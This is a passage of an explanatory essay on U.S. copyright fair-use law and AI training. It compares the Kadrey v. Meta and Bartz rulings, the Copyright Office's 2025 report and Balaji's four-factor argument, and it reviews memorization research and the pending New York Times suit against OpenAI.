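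That left dilution, which the authors had not mentioned in their complaint or in their own request for summary judgment. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on their sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. Against this they had a short discussion in an expert report, citing articles about AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Chhabria listed what it left unanswered:

- Can Llama, as opposed to some other model, write such books?
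- Do they compete with these authors' books?
- How many sales do they take?
- Would the threat be smaller if developers could not copy the books?

He granted that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality".

He also stressed that his ruling was narrow. The case was not a class action, so the ruling affects only the thirteen authors who sued, and he said it shows only that they "made the wrong arguments". Meta won because training was highly transformative, Llama could output almost nothing from the books, lost licensing fees did not count, and the authors had no real evidence of dilution. He did not need to predict that unlicensed training will usually be illegal, or that dilution will often win, to decide the case. Strictly speaking, he did not need to decide that dilution counts at all, since Meta would have won on this evidence either way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey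 v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes dilution as "potentially cognizable", which seems about right. Alsup's rejection of the authors' argument about competing works, by contrast, was one of his grounds for ruling in Anthropic's favour, though neither ruling binds other judges.

The judges also differed over piracy. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, training, and found them fair as well. Alsup had refused to judge Anthropic's library that way. The facts of the cases differed, since Anthropic kept books it had no plans to train on and Chhabria saw no evidence that Meta had done so. But Chhabria also noted that he disagreed with Alsup on this point.

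Kadrey was still pending in late 2026. The authors also accuse Meta of sharing pirated books with other users while downloading them, which is the only claim left in the case, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in June 2026 they asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his training ruling. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, had not reviewed the Bartz or Kadrey ruling when the Third Circuit decided Ross that September.

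Later plaintiffs seem to have acted on Chhabria's hint about evidence. Authors and publishers in three newer suits against Meta asked for documents on how well OpenAI's and Anthropic's models write literary works, but a magistrate judge refused, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026). PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reports that Chhabria has set the first trial in the related suits, in the case brought by Entrepreneur Media, for 3 May 2027.

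### Balaji's four factors in the two rulings

On factor one, both judges' rulings went against Balaji's view. He thought ChatGPT was too broad to have a single purpose, but Chhabria treated breadth as a point in Meta's favour. People use Llama to edit emails, translate passages and write skits, and several of the plaintiffs had themselves used chatbots for tasks such as finding recipes and getting tax advice, none of which are reasons to read a novel. Chhabria added in a footnote that training might be less transformative if the developer designed the model to write works that compete with its sources. Balaji's focus on substitutes could therefore still count against a narrower product.

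Factor two favored the authors in both cases, which is more than Balaji had predicted, but novels and memoirs are far more creative than the average web page. Meta argued that it wanted only the "functional elements" of the books. Chhabria answered that word order, word choice and syntax are how people express ideas, so the statistics a model learns about them are "the product of creative expression". This was the closest either judge came to Balaji's idea that a model takes in authors' creative choices. Chhabria, like Balaji, gave this factor little weight, so it made little difference.

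Both judges decided factor three for the developer, even though each developer had copied entire books. Balaji had assumed that judging the input would count against OpenAI. Chhabria found that copying whole books was reasonable for the purpose, since a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one. Alsup's ruling weakens the argument Balaji based on his entropy calculation. Alsup assumed that the models contained the books almost verbatim, which is more than Balaji was trying to prove, and still ruled for Anthropic. The deciding question was what text reached users, and Chhabria's order shows how to test this by prompting the model and counting the matching words.

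Balaji's analysis fared best on factor four, though only in Chhabria's ruling. Both judges rejected his argument about lost licence fees. But his claim that an answer can replace a web page without being "substantially similar" to it closely resembles Chhabria's dilution theory, and he published it eight months before the ruling. The arguments differ slightly, because Balaji described one answer replacing another, whereas Chhabria was concerned with the number of competing works.

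Chhabria thought that factual and practical writing, such as the answer in Balaji's floating-point example, might be especially vulnerable to competition from AI. That would help Balaji show harm. Copyright is weakest for that kind of writing, though Chhabria said it still protects how a journalist expresses the facts.

Balaji had better evidence of harm than the Kadrey authors did. He cited a measured fall in traffic, relative to a comparison group, at Stack Overflow, which competes with ChatGPT. (Meta trained early Llama models on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow.) This evidence still would not answer Chhabria's last question, which would require showing that programmers would have kept visiting the site if developers had trained their chatbots on everything except its pages.

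## The Copyright Office report, later measurements and the ChatGPT lawsuit

The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, gave its view of AI training a month before the two California rulings. Its report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), supports Balaji on some points that judges later decided against him, but it does not support his overall conclusion.

The Office released the report on 9 May 2025 as a "pre-publication version" and promised a final version with no substantive changes, which does not seem to have appeared. The Trump administration promptly tried to remove the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter. In June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay while her lawsuit over the firing continues, according to Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now*. Even a final version of the report would not bind judges, though it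 could carry persuasive weight, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

### Purpose as a matter of degree

Balaji thought it was hopeless to ask about the purpose of a product as broad as ChatGPT. The U.S. Copyright Office instead considers what a model does and how its developer deploys it, and treats how transformative the use is as a matter of degree. Training is most transformative when the model will serve research or a closed task such as content moderation. It is hardly transformative when a developer further trains an image model on a popular animated series and uses it to generate the characters. Training a music model to make new recordings for the same listeners as the originals falls in between, and the Office calls that kind of use "at best, modestly transformative".

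The Office thinks training a general model on a large and varied dataset "will often be transformative". It contrasts Raymond Chandler's novel *The Big Sleep* with a language model that can translate emails and correct grammar. This counts against Balaji's analysis of the first fair-use factor, since ChatGPT is a very general product.

The Office agrees with Balaji, however, that judges should look beyond the training step, because training alone is rarely the ultimate purpose. It also says that training may be more transformative if the developer stops the chatbot from providing excerpts, because the chatbot is then less able to substitute for the original works.

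The Office separately considers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up documents relevant to a question and uses them to write its answer. It considers this less likely to be transformative when the answer summarises or abridges the documents than when it links to them. Balaji's worry about substitution seems to fit retrieval better than training, because when a chatbot fetches a news article and condenses it to answer a reader's question, it is clear which source the answer replaced.

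### Two defences the Office rejected

AI companies told the U.S. Copyright Office that training is "non-expressive" because it only extracts statistics about language, an argument close to Sag's theory. The Office called this mistaken. It explained that developers train language models on passages that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models absorb how authors select and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. The Office regards that selection and arrangement as the essence of linguistic expression.

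Balaji also argued that a model takes in authors' creative choices, and the Copyright Office supports him on this point more clearly than any judge has. But the Office was describing what goes into a model, and an answer can draw on the model's general command of prose without containing any one author's expression.

The other defence was that training resembles human learning. The Office replied that a student may not copy every book in a library just because the purpose is education. It added that people retain imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas a developer makes perfect copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed and scale. Alsup accepted the comparison with human learning a month later, and Chhabria rejected it.

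The Office thinks that copying whole works ordinarily weighs against fair use under factor three. Google needed the full text of books to build a full-text search, but a chatbot does not need any particular book. However, the Office accepts that developers may need enormous numbers of entire works to match the performance of current models. If the purpose is transformative and effective safeguards keep protected text from users, the factor "may not weigh against fair use". Balaji had argued that factor three would not clearly support OpenAI even on the reading most favorable to the company. The Office's position is slightly better for developers, provided that their safeguards work.

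### Lost sales, dilution and licence fees

The U.S. Copyright Office recognises three kinds of market harm.

**Lost sales** occur when people get a copy, or something substantially similar, instead of the original. The Copyright Office's examples include pirated training libraries, models that reproduce their sources, and retrieval that meets a reader's need for an article. Balaji's idea of substitution was broader, since he thought an answer could replace a web page without resembling it.

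The Office also counted **dilution** as a market harm. It admitted that this was "uncharted territory" but argued that the Copyright Act refers to any "effect" on the potential market. Its reasoning about books was much like Chhabria's, but it also considered music. Machine-made songs can shrink musicians' share of streaming royalties, and the Office cited a man indicted for earning over $10 million by fraudulently streaming AI-generated tracks. It would also count harm from imitations of an author's style, although copyright doesn't protect style.

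That is hard to reconcile with a footnote in which the report accepts that market harm counts only if it affects an interest that copyright protects. Its example is someone who needs a single fact from a book, finds it in a Google snippet and doesn't buy the book. The lost sale does not count, because nobody owns the fact. Balaji's floating-point example has the same weakness.

The Copyright Office counts lost licence fees as harm under factor four where a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop. It acknowledged that this argument can be circular and that companies may have signed the existing deals for other reasons, but concluded that factor four will weigh against unlicensed training where licences are available to meet developers' needs. If the barriers to licensing prove insurmountable for some types of work, there is no market to harm and the factor may favour the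 developer.

This is a more careful version of Balaji's argument, and its result depends on the source of the material. National news outlets, record companies and stock-photo agencies own large, identifiable catalogues that they can license. Social media posts and user comments are much harder to license because so many people own them. The same is true of individual answers on Stack Overflow, although the Office notes that a platform could license such material in bulk if its users authorised it.

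The Office declined to judge specific cases but expected that some training would be fair use and some would not. It considered noncommercial research that does not reproduce the works likely to be fair use. It considered fair use unlikely when a developer copies expressive works from pirate sites to generate unrestricted competing content and licences are reasonably available. ChatGPT falls between these two cases. Balaji's claim that none of the four factors seems to favour it therefore goes further than the Office did on general-purpose models.

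### What happened to Stack Overflow

Balaji claims that ChatGPT displaces its sources and that a large amount of the training data remains in the model. Both are factual claims that researchers can test.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared it with sites including its Russian and Chinese counterparts, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. They found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users. This fits poorly with Burtch and colleagues' data, which suggested that newcomers were staying away, and it implies that the decline was not limited to easy questions.

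Activity on Stack Overflow has since shrunk to a small fraction of its former volume, but ChatGPT doesn't account for the whole fall. New questions were already declining before 2022. Programmers had complained for years about strict moderation, and many common questions already had answers. Technology companies also laid off many staff in late 2022 and 2023, and coding assistants inside programmers' editors gave them another reason not to visit. The comparison sites help to rule out causes that affected programmers everywhere, but not causes specific to Stack Overflow. The evidence for ChatGPT's effect is strongest in the first few months, when the drop was sudden and other causes had little time to act.

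### How much text a model keeps

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the storage capacity of language models by training small models on random strings of bits. These strings have no patterns to learn, so a model must have memorised anything it can predict about them. The models held about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and then relied increasingly on general patterns.

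A rough calculation shows what this implies for a large model. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters, so at the same rate it could hold about 250 billion bits. Meta trained it on around 15 trillion tokens. At four characters a token and Balaji's 0.95 bits per character, that comes to about 57 trillion bits:

(70 × 10⁹ × 3.6) / (15 × 10¹² × 4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.4%

The calculation extrapolates from a result for much smaller models, but even if it were off by a factor of ten, the model could store no more than a few per cent of its training data. Balaji's figures of 73% to 94% are consistent with this because they are percentages of a reply, not of the dataset.

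However, averages can hide large differences between books. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested particular books on models whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model a short passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with the exact next 50 tokens. Most models had not memorised most books. But for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, Llama 3.1 70B would produce the exact continuation more than half the time. The figure was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta. The most likely reason for the gap is that famous books, and quotations from them, appear many times in the training data.

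This method avoids the main faults of the entropy estimate. A model is very unlikely to write 50 consecutive tokens of a novel by chance, and the result is a share of the *book*, as factor three requires.

A model may contain text that its chatbot does not show people. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered about 77% of the same Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only about 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models. The results do show that Balaji was right that more than a trivial amount of protected text can survive training, at least for some books. They also suggest that a court would have to consider each work and product separately rather than rely on a single percentage for ChatGPT.

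### The lawsuit over ChatGPT

The case closest to Balaji's essay is still undecided. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and its suit is now part of a group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

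O'Brien reported that in November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers named Balaji in the case record as someone who might hold documents relevant to whether OpenAI had infringed wilfully.

In September 2026, Microsoft asked for a ruling that training on books and news is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. The news organisations urged Stein in October not to rule that way. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that they argued the companies want to be able to copy entire articles freely.

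In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, the U.S. Department of Justice had already urged Stein to reject any argument that training on copyrighted text violates copyright law. Lowenstein Sandler believes this was the government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases. The filing surprised key agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026) in *Scoop*. The government is not a party to the case, and Sag (2026) writes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the judge is "free to ignore" the filing.

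The U.S. Department of Justice argued for a strict separation between training and outputs. It said that training cannot substitute for anything because it shows nothing to the public, and that if ChatGPT reproduces an article, the court should judge that output as a separate use. The Department added that the Copyright Office's support for dilution deserves no deference.

Training and outputs are harder to separate than the Department suggests. To show that training is transformative, its lawyers pointed to what people do with the finished model, such as editing emails and translating text. They also counted the creative work people produce with it as a public benefit under factor four. Those benefits all come from outputs, so it is difficult to see why a judge should credit them to training but disregard the harm outputs do. Four weeks later, the Third Circuit judged Ross's training by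 the purpose of the finished product, though its ruling does not bind a court in New York.

### Dilution and licensing in New York

The Department's better argument against dilution is that an output that takes no protected expression cannot cause the relevant kind of harm merely by competing in the same genre. Its example was Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked. The Department argued that, by Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway something every time she published.

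Chhabria's objection about scale to Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren could also be raised against this example, because one writer like Didion could not flood the market for fiction. Even so, basing a ruling against OpenAI on market dilution would be a considerable step for Stein, since Chhabria discussed the theory without full argument in a case that Meta won.

The publishers can also make a narrower argument about retrieval. In comments quoted by the U.S. Copyright Office, the Times complained that AI products retrieve its latest articles and give readers summaries that remove the need to visit its site. This applies Balaji's substitution argument to an identifiable source. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked in October to file a brief supporting neither side. Rijo reports that the foundation thinks training was likely fair use but fetching web pages and reproducing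 them in answers likely is not. If Stein agrees, OpenAI could win on training and still face liability for fetching and reproducing web pages in ChatGPT's answers.

The U.S. Department of Justice warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licensing fees, and that the money would mostly go to established media. It took no position on whether licensing is feasible. Sag, whose brief is among the 20 that OpenAI has publicised, argues that licensing cannot extend to the billions of works that developers need, and that existing deals cover a tiny fraction of the data. His objection is strong against licensing the whole internet but much weaker in the Times's case, because the Times is a single owner with a large archive, the kind of seller the Copyright Office thought a developer could most easily pay.

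Balaji's argument about lost fees may also do better in New York than it did in California. The Copyright Office took its test for licensing markets from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1990s ruling by the appeals court whose decisions bind Stein. The judges counted lost fees even though the licensing system was incomplete. But Texaco had photocopied journal articles for its researchers' convenience, and the court did not consider that use transformative. OpenAI will say that training is completely different, so the licensing question probably depends on factor one here too.

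Stein had not ruled by early November 2026. In a related dispute in California, Concord and other music publishers accuse Anthropic of training Claude on their song lyrics and say it has produced nearly identical copies. The court heard that case in October 2026.
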